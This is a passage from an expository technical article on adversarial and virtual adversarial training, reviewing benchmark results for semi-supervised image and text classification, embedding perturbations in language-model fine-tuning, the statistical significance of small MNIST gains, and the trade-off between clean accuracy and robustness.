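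| VAT and entropy, large network | 4.28% | 13.15% |
| Temporal ensembling, with augmentation | 4.42% | 12.16% |
| VAT, large network, with augmentation | 5.42% | 11.36% |
| **VAT and entropy, large network, with augmentation** | **3.86%** | **10.55%** |

(Temporal ensembling, from another group, trains a network to agree with an average of its own earlier predictions.)

VAT with the entropy term had the lowest published error on both datasets, and augmentation lowered the error further. The CIFAR-10 experiment used labels more fairly, because its 1,000 validation images came from the 4,000 labelled ones.

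The most effective perturbations were sometimes large. On CIFAR-10, the best $\varepsilon$ produced images that Miyato and his co-authors described as close to total corruption. Larger values made the network smooth its predictions over images that no longer looked natural, and the test error rose.

### Boundaries in sparse regions

Unlabelled images can help a classifier only if their distribution gives information about the classes. VAT depends on the *low-density assumption*, also called the cluster assumption, that the boundaries between classes run through regions with few examples.

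In the logistic formula, the factor $P(1-P)$ is 0.25 for an input on the decision boundary and only 0.045 for one with a score margin of 3 or −3. If the weights stay the same size, the total penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of inputs near the boundary. Training can reduce it without labels by moving the boundary to a region with fewer inputs.

Miyato and his co-authors showed this with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. Early in training, the decision boundary cut through clusters of points, and the penalty was high there. As training continued, the boundary moved into the gaps between clusters, and the model gave each cluster the label of the labelled points inside it.

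The assumption suits handwritten digits, since few images are halfway between a 3 and an 8. It fails when a task divides a continuous range. Suppose a classifier must predict from people's heights whether they are taller than average. Most people are close to the average, so the correct boundary lies where the data are densest, and VAT would push the learned boundary towards heights that few people have. With only a few labels, the ordinary loss may be too weak to prevent this. Hirose, Irobe and Kanamori (2026), in *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite*, warn that when such assumptions fail, adding unlabelled data can produce a worse classifier than using the labelled data alone.

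VAT can also fail when the classes are well separated. Suzuki and Sato (2020), in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning*, trained a network on two half-moons with 10 labelled and 30 unlabelled points in each. VAT smooths the prediction only within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each point, so it does not connect two points that are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. When $\varepsilon$ was small, the boundary cut across a moon through a gap between its points. When $\varepsilon$ was large, the perturbations reached the other moon, so the network could not keep the penalty low around points of both classes.

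For images, Suzuki and Sato replaced part of the perturbation with the most damaging shift, rotation or stretch, which can change an image's pixels a lot without changing its class. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, this gave an error of 11.70%, compared with 13.68% for VAT with the entropy term. Gradually increasing the perturbation size during training reduced the error to 11.26%. Random transformations alone gave 12.71%, so knowing which changes preserve the class helped more than VAT's search for the worst direction.

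### The 2018 re-evaluation

The early comparisons mixed results from different networks, optimizers and amounts of tuning. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018), Oliver, Odena and colleagues at Google Brain, including Goodfellow, tested the main methods on one modern network. They gave each method, and a baseline that used only the labelled images, 1,000 trials of automatic tuning.

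| Method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 20.26% | 12.83% |
| Pseudo-labels | 17.78% | 7.62% |
| Π-model | 16.37% | 7.19% |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87% | 5.65% |
| VAT | 13.86% | 5.63% |
| **VAT and entropy** | **13.13%** | **5.35%** |

Pseudo-labelling trains the network on its own confident predictions. The Π-model penalizes differences between predictions under random noise and augmentation, and Mean Teacher compares the network with a running average of its earlier parameters. VAT had the lowest error on both datasets, although its lead over Mean Teacher on SVHN was negligible. Miyato and colleagues had not reported how their CIFAR-10 network did with the 4,000 labelled images alone, so this comparison was also better evidence of how much VAT contributed. On CIFAR-10, training with VAT led to about a third fewer mistakes than training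 on the labelled images alone.

Other results in the study were less favourable to semi-supervised learning in general. A network trained first on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and then on the 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images had an error of 12.09%, lower than VAT's. When Oliver and colleagues removed the 252 ImageNet classes that resembled those in CIFAR-10, the error rose to 12.91%, still slightly lower than VAT's. A larger network with strong regularization reached 13.4% without any extra images. Pretraining did not help on SVHN, however, presumably because house numbers look different from ImageNet photographs.

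They also trained networks to classify six kinds of animal, using unlabelled images that included some from other classes. When the labelled and unlabelled classes overlapped little, using the unlabelled images could be worse than ignoring them. The methods had no mechanism for detecting that a photograph of a truck belonged to none of the six classes. Oliver and his co-authors did not retune the methods for this experiment, so better settings might have reduced the harm.

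Their last criticism was about validation sets. They calculated that, in the worst case, estimating an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 labelled images. When they cut the SVHN validation set to a tenth of the size of the labelled training set, they could no longer tell which method was best. VAT usually needs only one number tuned, but someone with very few labels might not be able to tune even that.

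### VAT in recent comparisons

Most newer methods for images rely more on augmentation. FixMatch, from 2020, is typical. It uses the network to predict a label for a lightly altered image, keeps the label only if its predicted probability is high, and trains the network to give the same label to a heavily altered copy. The benchmark *USB* (2022) compared 14 methods using pretrained transformer networks. VAT tied for twelfth on images, with an average error of 34.6%, compared with 26.4% for the best method.

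VAT's results in *USB* vary widely. With 200 labels on CIFAR-100, VAT reduced the error from 35.6% to 31.6%. With 20 labels on STL-10, it raised the error from 47.0% to 52.0%. On spoken keyword recognition with 50 labels, its error of 2.18% was the lowest of all the methods tested and almost as low as training with every label. On music classification with 100 labels, its error was 79.5%, compared with 52.2% from training on the labelled recordings alone. Without pretraining, VAT barely learned CIFAR-100 from 400 labels. *USB* suggests that 400 labels were too few to guide the unlabelled images into the correct clusters.

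Many image comparisons no longer include VAT. *Beyond Distribution Estimation* (2026) uses FixMatch, FreeMatch, SoftMatch and CGMatch as its general semi-supervised baselines, and *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) builds on FixMatch and four later methods. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) starts from large pretrained vision models and uses their predictions as labels for further training.

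The method is still used on more specialized data. In *Semi-Supervised Learning for Lensed Quasar Detection*, Sweeney, Krone-Martins and colleagues (2025) used it to search for lensed quasars, which appear several times in the sky because a galaxy in front of them bends their light. Astronomers knew of only about 650, but had millions of unlabelled images. A convolutional network trained with VAT was one of the group's two most successful models, and their search led to the discovery of a new lensed quasar.

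Other groups have adapted parts of VAT. *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (Terjék, 2019) uses VAT's power iteration to find where a network changes fastest and so stabilize the training of image generators. *Advancing Real-World Parking Slot Detection with Large-Scale Dataset and Semi-Supervised Baseline* (2025) perturbs a detector's internal features, and *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) uses the perturbations to create extra training examples of radio signals. *CPDA* (2026) uses the VAT penalty to help a time-series classifier adapt to data from a new source. VAT is probably attractive partly because it doesn't require anyone to know which alterations leave the class unchanged, which is much harder to judge for a radio signal than for a photograph.

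## Perturbing word embeddings for text classification

All the methods so far add a small number to each part of the input, which makes sense for pixels but not for words. Text classifiers of this period usually started from *one-hot vectors*, which have a one in the word's position and zeros everywhere else. Adding 0.01 to every entry gives a vector that doesn't represent any word. The smallest change that produces a valid text is replacing one word with another, which can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

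In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016), Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow perturbed the network's word embeddings instead. An *embedding* is a list of a few hundred numbers that the network learns for each word and uses in place of the word. These numbers can change by any amount, so the usual gradient calculation works.

### The classifier and its pretraining

The classifier was an LSTM (long short-term memory) network that processed a text one word at a time and updated its 1,024 hidden activations after each word. A small layer of rectified linear units and an output layer then turned the final activations into class probabilities.

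Before training the classifier, Miyato and colleagues trained the LSTM as a language model to predict the next word in both the labelled and unlabelled texts, which requires no labels. This followed a method that Andrew Dai and Quoc Le introduced in 2015. The classifier started with the language model's embeddings and LSTM weights. The baseline used dropout on the embeddings and had the same pretraining, so any improvement from VAT was beyond what the baseline had already gained from the unlabelled texts.

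### Why the embeddings need normalizing

Because the network learns its embeddings, it could make a fixed perturbation harmless by learning very large embeddings, just as maxout networks could by enlarging their hidden activations. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues replaced the embedding $v_k$ of each word $k$ with a normalized version:

$$\bar{v}_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}, \qquad \mathrm{E}(v) = \sum_j f_j v_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(v) = \sum_j f_j \bigl(v_j - \mathrm{E}(v)\bigr)^2$$

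Here $f_j$ is the frequency of word $j$ in the training texts, and the formula applies to each coordinate separately. Multiplying all the embeddings by ten leaves the normalized embeddings unchanged, because the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. Normalization by itself did not improve the classifier. The baseline's error on the movie reviews described below was 7.33% without it and 7.39% with it.

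Normalization also makes the perturbation size easier to interpret. Each coordinate has a variance of one, so a 256-dimensional embedding typically has a norm of about 16, and the concatenated embeddings of an average 239-word review have a norm of about 250. An $\varepsilon$ of 5, which worked well for both adversarial methods, is about 2% of that.

### The two losses

Joining the normalized embeddings of a text gives one vector, $s$. The adversarial perturbation $r_{\text{adv}}$ is the $L_2$ gradient step, applied to $s$ instead of an image. A single limit on the perturbation's $L_2$ norm covers the whole text, so the words that affect the loss most receive most of the perturbation. Adversarial training minimizes the clean loss plus the average loss at $s + r_{\text{adv}}$ over the labelled texts.

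VAT finds the perturbation $r_v$ with one power iteration, as for images, and adds to the loss the average divergence between the predictions at $s$ and $s + r_v$ over both labelled and unlabelled texts. Miyato and colleagues also tried both extra terms together, with the same $\varepsilon$ for each. They tuned only $\varepsilon$ and the dropout rate separately for each method.

### Results on reviews and news articles

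IMDB is a set of movie reviews that a classifier must label as positive or negative. It has 25,000 training reviews, 25,000 test reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones. RCV1 consists of Reuters news articles, which Miyato and colleagues sorted into 55 topics. It has 15,564 training articles, 49,838 test articles and 668,640 unlabelled ones.

| Training | IMDB test error | RCV1 test error |
|---|---|---|
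| Baseline | 7.39% | 7.40% |
| Random perturbations, labelled texts | 7.20% | not reported |
| Random perturbations, all texts | 6.78% | not reported |
| Adversarial | 6.21% | 7.12% |
| VAT | **5.91%** | 7.05% |
| Adversarial and VAT | 6.09% | 6.97% |
| Adversarial and VAT, bidirectional LSTM | 6.02% | **6.68%** |
| Best earlier result | 5.94% | 7.15% |

(A bidirectional LSTM reads the text both forwards and backwards. Rie Johnson and Tong Zhang had obtained both of the earlier results, with a bidirectional LSTM on IMDB and a convolutional network on RCV1.)

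On IMDB, VAT made 370 fewer mistakes than the baseline, a reduction of a fifth. The test set is too large for chance in the choice of reviews to explain this difference. But VAT made only about eight fewer mistakes than the best earlier result, so those two are effectively tied. On RCV1, combining the two methods removed about 6% of the baseline's mistakes.

Random perturbations helped much less than adversarial ones, which shows how much the direction matters. With labelled reviews only, random perturbations removed about 48 mistakes, while adversarial training removed about 295. With all the reviews, they removed about 150, two-fifths as many as VAT. An average review has about 61,000 embedding coordinates, so the effects of a random perturbation cancel out even more than they do on an image of a digit. Miyato and colleagues called it a common misconception that adversarial training is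 the same as training on noisy examples.

Both methods also reduced error on Amazon reviews of electronics, from 6.24% to 5.61% with adversarial training and 5.54% with VAT. The DBpedia task is to sort Wikipedia pages into 14 categories, and every training page has a label. Error on that task fell from 0.90% to 0.79% with adversarial training and 0.76% with VAT.

The exception was Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short extracts from movie reviews. Adversarial training reduced the error from 17.9% to 16.8%, but VAT raised it to 19.1%. The dataset had fewer than 10,000 labelled extracts, averaging 20 words, while the unlabelled data consisted of nearly eight million Amazon reviews. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the VAT term had outweighed the ordinary loss, so that the network learned to keep its predictions stable more than to make them correct.

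Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) reimplemented both methods in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* and confirmed most of these results. On IMDB, adversarial training reduced the error from 7.05% to 6.12%, and VAT reduced it to 5.69%. VAT also reduced the error on Rotten Tomatoes, from 17.36% to 14.26%, so the earlier failure was not inherent in the method. Sato's group used early stopping and the 2016 experiments did not, which may explain the difference. Both methods also helped on RCV1, but the baseline error was 12.01% because the group lacked the computing resources for large-scale pretraining. Pretraining may therefore have contributed much more to the 2016 RCV1 result than adversarial training.

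### The neighbours of "good" and "bad"

A language model tends to give "good" and "bad" similar embeddings because they appear in the same places in sentences. This is unhelpful for judging reviews. In the baseline classifier, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good". It was sixth with random perturbations, 19th after adversarial training, and 21st after VAT. Among the neighbours of "bad", "good" fell from fourth to 36th with both methods.

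Miyato and colleagues explained that adversarial training pushes apart words with the same grammatical role but opposite meanings because it stops a small change from reversing the meaning of a sentence. The perturbations used in training are probably too small to turn "good" into "bad". The two words have a cosine distance of 0.36 in the baseline model, which puts them about 14 apart if both embeddings have the typical length of 16, while the perturbation to a whole review can have a length of only 5.

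Sato and colleagues also found that the perturbations barely pointed towards any real word. The word that best matched the perturbation of "practise" was the misspelling "UNFORTUNETELY". When they allowed each embedding to move only towards its ten nearest words, the error rates on IMDB hardly changed, at 6.08% for adversarial training and 5.66% for VAT. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on moving embeddings in meaningless directions.

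### A regularizer with no attacker

Adversarial training on images can serve as both a defense against attacks and a regularizer. An adversarial digit is still an image that somebody could submit to a classifier, so training on it might be worthwhile for security even if clean test error stays the same. A perturbed word embedding, however, matches no word, and an attacker who can only submit text presumably has no access to the embedding layer. Miyato and colleagues therefore proposed their method "exclusively as a means of regularizing a text classifier" and judged it by its performance on unaltered text. Their experiments thus provide unusually clear evidence for the regularizing effect.

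Training on perturbed embeddings might also make a classifier more resistant to replaced words, so the method is not completely separate from security. The word-directed perturbations of Sato and colleagues can be turned back into text. In one case, replacing "this" with "that" made a classifier label a scathing review as positive, and an attacker could easily submit the altered review.

### Fine-tuning pretrained language models

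By 2019, researchers usually started from a large pretrained network such as BERT or RoBERTa and *fine-tuned* it, training it further on labelled examples of one task. A very large network can easily overfit when fine-tuned on only a few thousand examples, so regularizers had a new use.

In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) studied how adversarial training affects generalization, explicitly setting aside its security benefits. They noted that it was widely thought to reduce clean accuracy on images, by as much as 10% on CIFAR-10, but that language models had shown the opposite. FreeLB takes several small gradient steps on the embeddings, computes the parameter gradient at each one, and updates the parameters once using the average. It raised BERT's overall score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8.

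*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) used a penalty much like VAT's, with a max-norm limit on the perturbation, and also discouraged each update from changing the model's predictions too much. Together, the two techniques raised BERT's accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI, a much larger one. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) extended the idea to pretraining and reported better generalization and robustness.

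FreeLB did not normalize embeddings, but He, Liu and colleagues (2020) did in *DeBERTa*, because they found that embedding lengths varied more in larger models and made adversarial training unstable. They perturbed the normalized embeddings while fine-tuning a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 89.9 on the SuperGLUE language benchmark, just above the human baseline of 89.8. They left a fuller study of the method for later, so it is unclear how much it contributed to that score.

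### Embedding perturbations in 2026

Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, returned to the fast gradient sign step, applying it to the embeddings during parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of parameters. Uri Shaham had also co-written one of the 2015 papers on robust optimization. The table shows the 2026 paper's accuracies on clean text for BERT with LoRA, a popular parameter-efficient method, averaged over five runs. Banking77 consists of customers' questions to a bank.

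| Training data used | Banking77, ordinary | Banking77, adversarial | IMDB, ordinary | IMDB, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91.6% | 91.8% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 82.5% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.6% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 43.3% | 84.6% | 85.2% |

On Banking77, the gain from adversarial training was negligible with all the data and large with 5% of it. On IMDB, the gain was about half a point regardless of the amount of data, and even the best of these models made more mistakes than the 2016 LSTM baseline. The gain also depended on the number of trained parameters. With a DeBERTa model trained on a small part of Banking77, adversarial training raised accuracy by 23.6 points when using LoRA but by only 1.3 points when fine-tuning the whole network.

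Perturbing embeddings gave mixed results when the model had to write an answer. Cohen and colleagues trained small Llama models on 200 examples from each of two question-answering datasets. On one, FreeLB lowered the score on clean questions from 58.9 to 57.0 and SMART lowered it to 52.6. On the other, FreeLB raised the score from 68.1 to 76.6, while SMART lowered it slightly. The best method on both datasets altered the text instead of the embeddings. It used a language model to write altered versions of each example, then trained on the version with the highest loss.

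NEFTune, from 2023, also returned to random noise, adding it to the embeddings while a model learns to follow instructions. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) cites a rise from 29.8% to 64.7% for a Llama 2 model on AlpacaEval, a test in which another model judges the answers. This rise is not comparable with the much smaller changes that random perturbations made in 2016, which were measured in classification error. On the two question-answering datasets of Cohen and colleagues, NEFTune added only about one point to the clean score. *Learning Perturbations to Extrapolate Your LLM* (2026) trains a second network to produce the perturbations. This improved language modelling on text from other sources, but did not always give the best results on text like the training data.

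Other recent work does use embedding perturbations for security. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists VAT and a penalty on the embedding gradient among ways to make language models more robust, and notes that such penalties usually require less computation than adversarial training but may protect less well against targeted attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training with larger embedding perturbations lowers an upper bound on the error under attacks on the input itself. Training on perturbed embeddings may therefore help against adversarial text, even though an attacker could not submit those embeddings directly.

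## How large the gains were and whether they lasted

In most experiments from 2013 to 2016, clean test error was lower after adversarial training, but several of the best-known gains amounted to a few dozen test examples or fewer. Some of these gains are small enough to be due to chance. Starting in late 2016, researchers tried the method on much larger datasets and with stronger attacks, and clean accuracy usually fell.

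### Chance differences on 10,000 digits

A test set is only a sample of the inputs a network might meet, so another 10,000 digits would give a somewhat different error count. Suppose two networks make $M_1$ and $M_2$ mistakes on $n$ test examples. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{M_1\Bigl(1-\frac{M_1}{n}\Bigr) + M_2\Bigl(1-\frac{M_2}{n}\Bigr)}$$

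In the first maxout result, the number of mistakes fell from 94 to 84. The standard error of that difference is about 13, which is larger than the improvement of 10. Researchers often use two standard errors as a threshold, and chance alone produces a difference at least that large about one time in twenty.

| Comparison | Fewer mistakes | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maxout network, 0.94% to 0.84% | 10 | 13 | 0.8 |
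| Small maxout to large adversarially trained one, 0.94% to 0.782% | 16 | 13 | 1.2 |
| Large maxout network, 1.14% to 0.782% | 36 | 14 | 2.6 |
| Plain MNIST network to max-norm adversarial training | 32 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Plain MNIST network to VAT | 47 | 13 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 network with dropout to VAT | 86 | 34 | 2.5 |
| IMDB baseline to VAT | 370 | 56 | 6.6 |

The differences in the two comparisons with the 0.94% network could easily be due to chance. The text result is very unlikely to be due to chance, partly because IMDB has 25,000 test reviews and a higher error rate, which leaves many more mistakes to remove.

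This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because both networks classify the same digits and tend to misclassify the same badly written ones. A paired test, such as McNemar's, counts only the digits that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. If the first network alone misclassifies $b$ digits and the second alone misclassifies $c$, the difference is $b-c$, and its standard error, if the networks are equally good, is $\sqrt{b+c}$. Suppose the two small maxout networks shared 60 mistakes. Then $b=34$, $c=24$, and the difference of 10 is 1.3 standard errors. With 80 shared mistakes, $b=14$, $c=4$, and the same difference is 2.4 standard errors. A paired test could therefore have shown that the first result was decent evidence, but Goodfellow and his co-authors published only each network's total number of mistakes.

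Repeating the training with new random seeds does not solve this problem. Goodfellow and colleagues reported five runs of the large maxout network, and the number of mistakes had a standard deviation of about 3 across runs, which measures the effect of the starting weights and the order of the batches. All five networks were tested on the same digits, so if those digits happened to favor adversarial training, all five benefited. The standard deviation from the choice of test digits is about 9, and averaging more runs would barely reduce it.

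The two kinds of error can differ greatly in size, as they do in the comparison of VAT with $L_2$ adversarial training on MNIST. VAT made seven fewer mistakes on average over ten runs. That difference is nearly four standard errors based on the variation between seeds, so VAT almost certainly does better on these particular 10,000 digits. But it is only 0.6 standard errors based on the sampling of test digits, if the results are treated as independent.

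### Other weaknesses in the early evidence

The maxout comparison with the best ratio, 2.6, is also the least controlled, because the new early-stopping rule may account for some of the gain of 36 digits.

Tuning was also unequal in the 2015 MNIST experiments of Miyato and colleagues. They tuned the perturbation size for each perturbation method on the validation digits, but the plain network had no regularizer to tune. That network used batch normalization but neither dropout nor weight decay, so beating it doesn't show that VAT improves on the usual regularizers. For max-norm adversarial training, they searched only perturbation sizes between 0.05 and 0.1, although the maxout experiments had used 0.25.

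All the MNIST results also depend on one test set, which researchers had used since the 1990s. Suppose ten groups each try a useless new method on a network that averages 90 mistakes. If their results were independent, the luckiest group would make about 75 mistakes and might well publish. Yadav and Bottou recovered 50,000 previously unreleased test digits, which let them check whether this kind of luck had distorted the published results. Error rates on the new digits differed slightly from the published ones, but the ranking of classifiers mostly held. They attributed this to the benefit of comparing classifiers on the same digits.

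Several groups found gains with different networks, and the gains on text and with few labels are too large for these objections to explain. I would rely on this evidence rather than on any single MNIST result. The early work lacked evidence on large images, since nearly all of it used images of 32 by 32 pixels or smaller.

### How much random noise achieves

If random perturbations reduced clean error as much as adversarial ones, the search for the worst direction would be wasted. Researchers compared them directly in five sets of experiments:

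| Experiment | No perturbation | Random | Adversarial | Share of gain from random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, max-norm adversarial training | 1.11% | 0.843% | 0.788% | 83% |
| MNIST, VAT | 1.11% | 0.843% | 0.637% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10, VAT | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% | 43% |
| IMDB, adversarial training (Miyato) | 7.39% | 7.20% | 6.21% | 16% |
| IMDB, VAT (Miyato) | 7.39% | 6.78% | 5.91% | 41% |
| IMDB, adversarial training (Sato) | 7.05% | 6.74% | 6.12% | 33% |
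| IMDB, VAT (Sato) | 7.05% | 6.44% | 5.69% | 45% |
| DBpedia, adversarial training | 0.90% | 0.85% | 0.79% | 45% |

Random perturbations improved results in every comparison, but always by less than adversarial ones. On MNIST, random perturbations achieved over half of VAT's improvement and most of the improvement from max-norm adversarial training. On text, choosing the worst direction accounted for a larger share of the improvement, and Sato and colleagues found the same in their reimplementation. Several of these shares are rough. On DBpedia, for instance, random perturbations led to 35 fewer errors on 70,000 pages, a difference of about one standard error.

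The image experiments also used VAT's objective with the random perturbations, so some of the gain in the "random" column may come from that objective. Training on plain noisy inputs might do worse.

Miyato and colleagues explained the remaining difference with the matrix $H$, which describes how the prediction changes around an input. For small perturbations, VAT penalizes the largest eigenvalue of $H$, while random perturbations penalize the sum of all the eigenvalues. More exactly, a random perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ in $n$ dimensions changes the prediction by an average of

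$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2n}\,(\mu_1 + \mu_2 + \dots + \mu_n)$$

compared with $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\mu_1$ for VAT. With ten classes at most nine eigenvalues are above zero, so on a 784-pixel digit the random penalty is at most about 1% of VAT's at the same length. To make up for this, a random perturbation must be at least nine times as long, and a perturbation of that length may spoil the image. Raising the penalty's weight is another remedy, but VAT stayed ahead in the nine-sample comparison even when random perturbations had a weight of 7.

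The gain also depended on the number of labels. With 100 labelled digits, VAT's error was about a fifth of the error with random perturbations. With 1,000, the errors were 1.27% for VAT and 1.58% for random perturbations, a difference close to the variation between runs. Perturbing in the worst direction seems to help most when the labels give little information about where the boundaries should go.

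### Adversarial training on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio published the first large test, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, in November 2016. They trained Inception v3, a deep convolutional network, on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 50 machines, each processing 32 images at a time, and replaced 16 of every 32 with adversarial versions made from the network's current parameters. Each adversarial image had 0.3 times the weight of an unmodified one, so adversarial images made up about 23% of the total weight in the loss, compared with half in the maxout experiments.

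They did not use the ordinary fast gradient sign step for their main results. Instead of moving away from the correct label, they moved towards $y_{LL}$, the class that the network considered least likely:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y_{LL})\bigr)$$

They made this change because of an effect they called *label leaking*. The ordinary step uses the correct label to choose the perturbation, so the network can learn to recognize the label from the perturbation. After training on such images, one network classified 88.7% of perturbed photographs correctly but only 76.6% of clean ones. The maxout network from 2014 leaked labels too, but on only 79 of the 10,000 test digits.

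The program drew a separate perturbation size $\varepsilon$ for each image, between 0 and 16 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, because networks trained with a single size resisted only perturbations of that size. It trained on clean images alone for the first 10,000 of about 150,000 updates.

Clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6% on 50,000 validation images, a difference of 400 mistakes, or about three standard errors. A deeper network's accuracy fell from 78.7% to 78.1%. The method worked as a defence against one-step attacks, raising accuracy at $\varepsilon=16$ from 29.5% to 73.9%, but it hardly helped against attacks that take many small steps.

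How much accuracy the network lost depended on how many adversarial images it trained on:

| Adversarial images per batch of 32 | Clean accuracy | Attacked, $\varepsilon=2$ | Attacked, $\varepsilon=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 31.5% | 29.7% |
| 4 | **78.3%** | 71.7% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 78.1% | 73.2% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 77.6% | **73.8%** | 75.4% |
| 24 | 77.1% | 73.0% | **76.0%** |
| 32 | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.8% |

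Training with four adversarial images per batch gave most of the resistance to adversarial examples without measurably reducing accuracy on clean images. But even this small number did not produce the accuracy gain that researchers had seen on MNIST.

Another comparison, after 90,000 updates, included random noise. Clean accuracy was 76.8% with ordinary training, 76.5% and 76.6% with two kinds of noise, 76.3% with the least-likely-class step and 74.9% with the ordinary fast gradient sign step. It was also 76.8% with an $L_2$ gradient step, but this is weak evidence about the $L_2$ method because the perturbation was so small. Its length was at most 16 units, spread over some 268,000 pixel values, so it changed a typical value by about 0.03 on the 255-point scale.

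Kurakin and his co-authors suggested that adversarial training acts as a regularizer, and that ImageNet networks did not need another. A regularizer helps a network that overfits a small dataset by narrowing the gap between training and test error. The best ImageNet networks still had high training error, and a regularizer could raise that error by more than it narrowed the gap. They advised using adversarial training when a model overfits or when security against adversarial examples matters.

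The explanation is sensible, but their results only partly support it. If the network had too much regularization, removing some should have helped. When they switched off dropout, label smoothing (which trains towards slightly less certain labels) or both, clean accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points. The deeper network lost less accuracy (0.6 points rather than 0.8), which fits the explanation better, but a difference that small could be due to chance. They also contrasted ImageNet with the small datasets, where they thought clean accuracy had not fallen, although Huang and colleagues had already found a drop from 88.1% to 86.4% on CIFAR-10.

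### Training against many-step attacks

The one-step networks were easy to fool with several steps, so the next advance in security was to train on several steps as well. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. The program starts from a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the image and repeats

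$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\bigl(x_t + a\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y))\bigr)$$

where $a$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has gone more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the limit. This searches the min-max objective's inner problem much more thoroughly than a single step. From many different starting points it reached similar losses, which suggested that much worse perturbations would be hard to find with gradients.

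| Dataset | Perturbation and steps | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, PGD training | Attacked, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3, 40 steps of 0.01 | 99.2% | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 7 steps of 2/255 | 95.2% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

On CIFAR-10, PGD training added about 790 mistakes on 10,000 clean photographs, a difference of twenty standard errors by the earlier formula. On MNIST it added about 40 mistakes, whereas the early result was a decrease.

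Training on PGD examples needed larger models, as adversarial training of the maxout networks had. The smallest networks that Madry and his co-authors tried learned to classify digits with ordinary training, but gave every image the same label when trained on PGD examples. Enlarging the maxout network had brought its error on clean images below the original level, but even the widest CIFAR-10 network remained less accurate on clean images than it was with ordinary training.

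### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argued that some tasks force a choice between clean accuracy and resistance to attacks. The paper proved this for an artificial task with two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$. The first feature equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 0.95, and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small, so each one predicts $y$ only very weakly.

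With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. The average of all the weak features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time, and an ordinary classifier will rely on it. If an attacker moves every feature by $\varepsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$, the average moves to $-0.03y$ and the classifier is almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

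No cleverer classifier can escape the problem. Let $e_1$ be a classifier's error rate on examples whose first feature agrees with the label, and $e_2$ its error rate on the rest. Its clean error is $\delta = p\,e_1 + (1-p)\,e_2$. By shifting the weak features, the attacker makes an example whose first feature agrees with its label look exactly like an example of the other class whose first feature disagrees. The classifier then gives the original label only when it makes a mistake of the second kind, with probability $e_2$. Accuracy under attack is therefore at most

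$$p\,e_2 + (1-p)\,e_1 \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For $p=0.95$ the limit is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% accuracy on clean data can have at most 19% accuracy under attack. More training data would not change this, because the limit comes from the task.

Whether the weak features remain useful depends on the size of the perturbation. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ instead of 0.06, the attacked average still has mean $0.02y$ and its sign is right 98% of the time, so there is no reason to give up the weak features. This fits what Tsipras and his co-authors found in real networks trained on full datasets, where clean accuracy declined as the perturbations grew.

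They also varied the amount of training data. With few examples, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST. The gain shrank as they added examples, and eventually the adversarially trained networks did worse than ordinary ones. Both their theory and the older view of adversarial training as a regularizer can explain this. Many weak clues in a small dataset are coincidences, so ignoring them prevents overfitting. As the dataset grows, the clues that still hold are mostly real, and a network that ignores them loses information.

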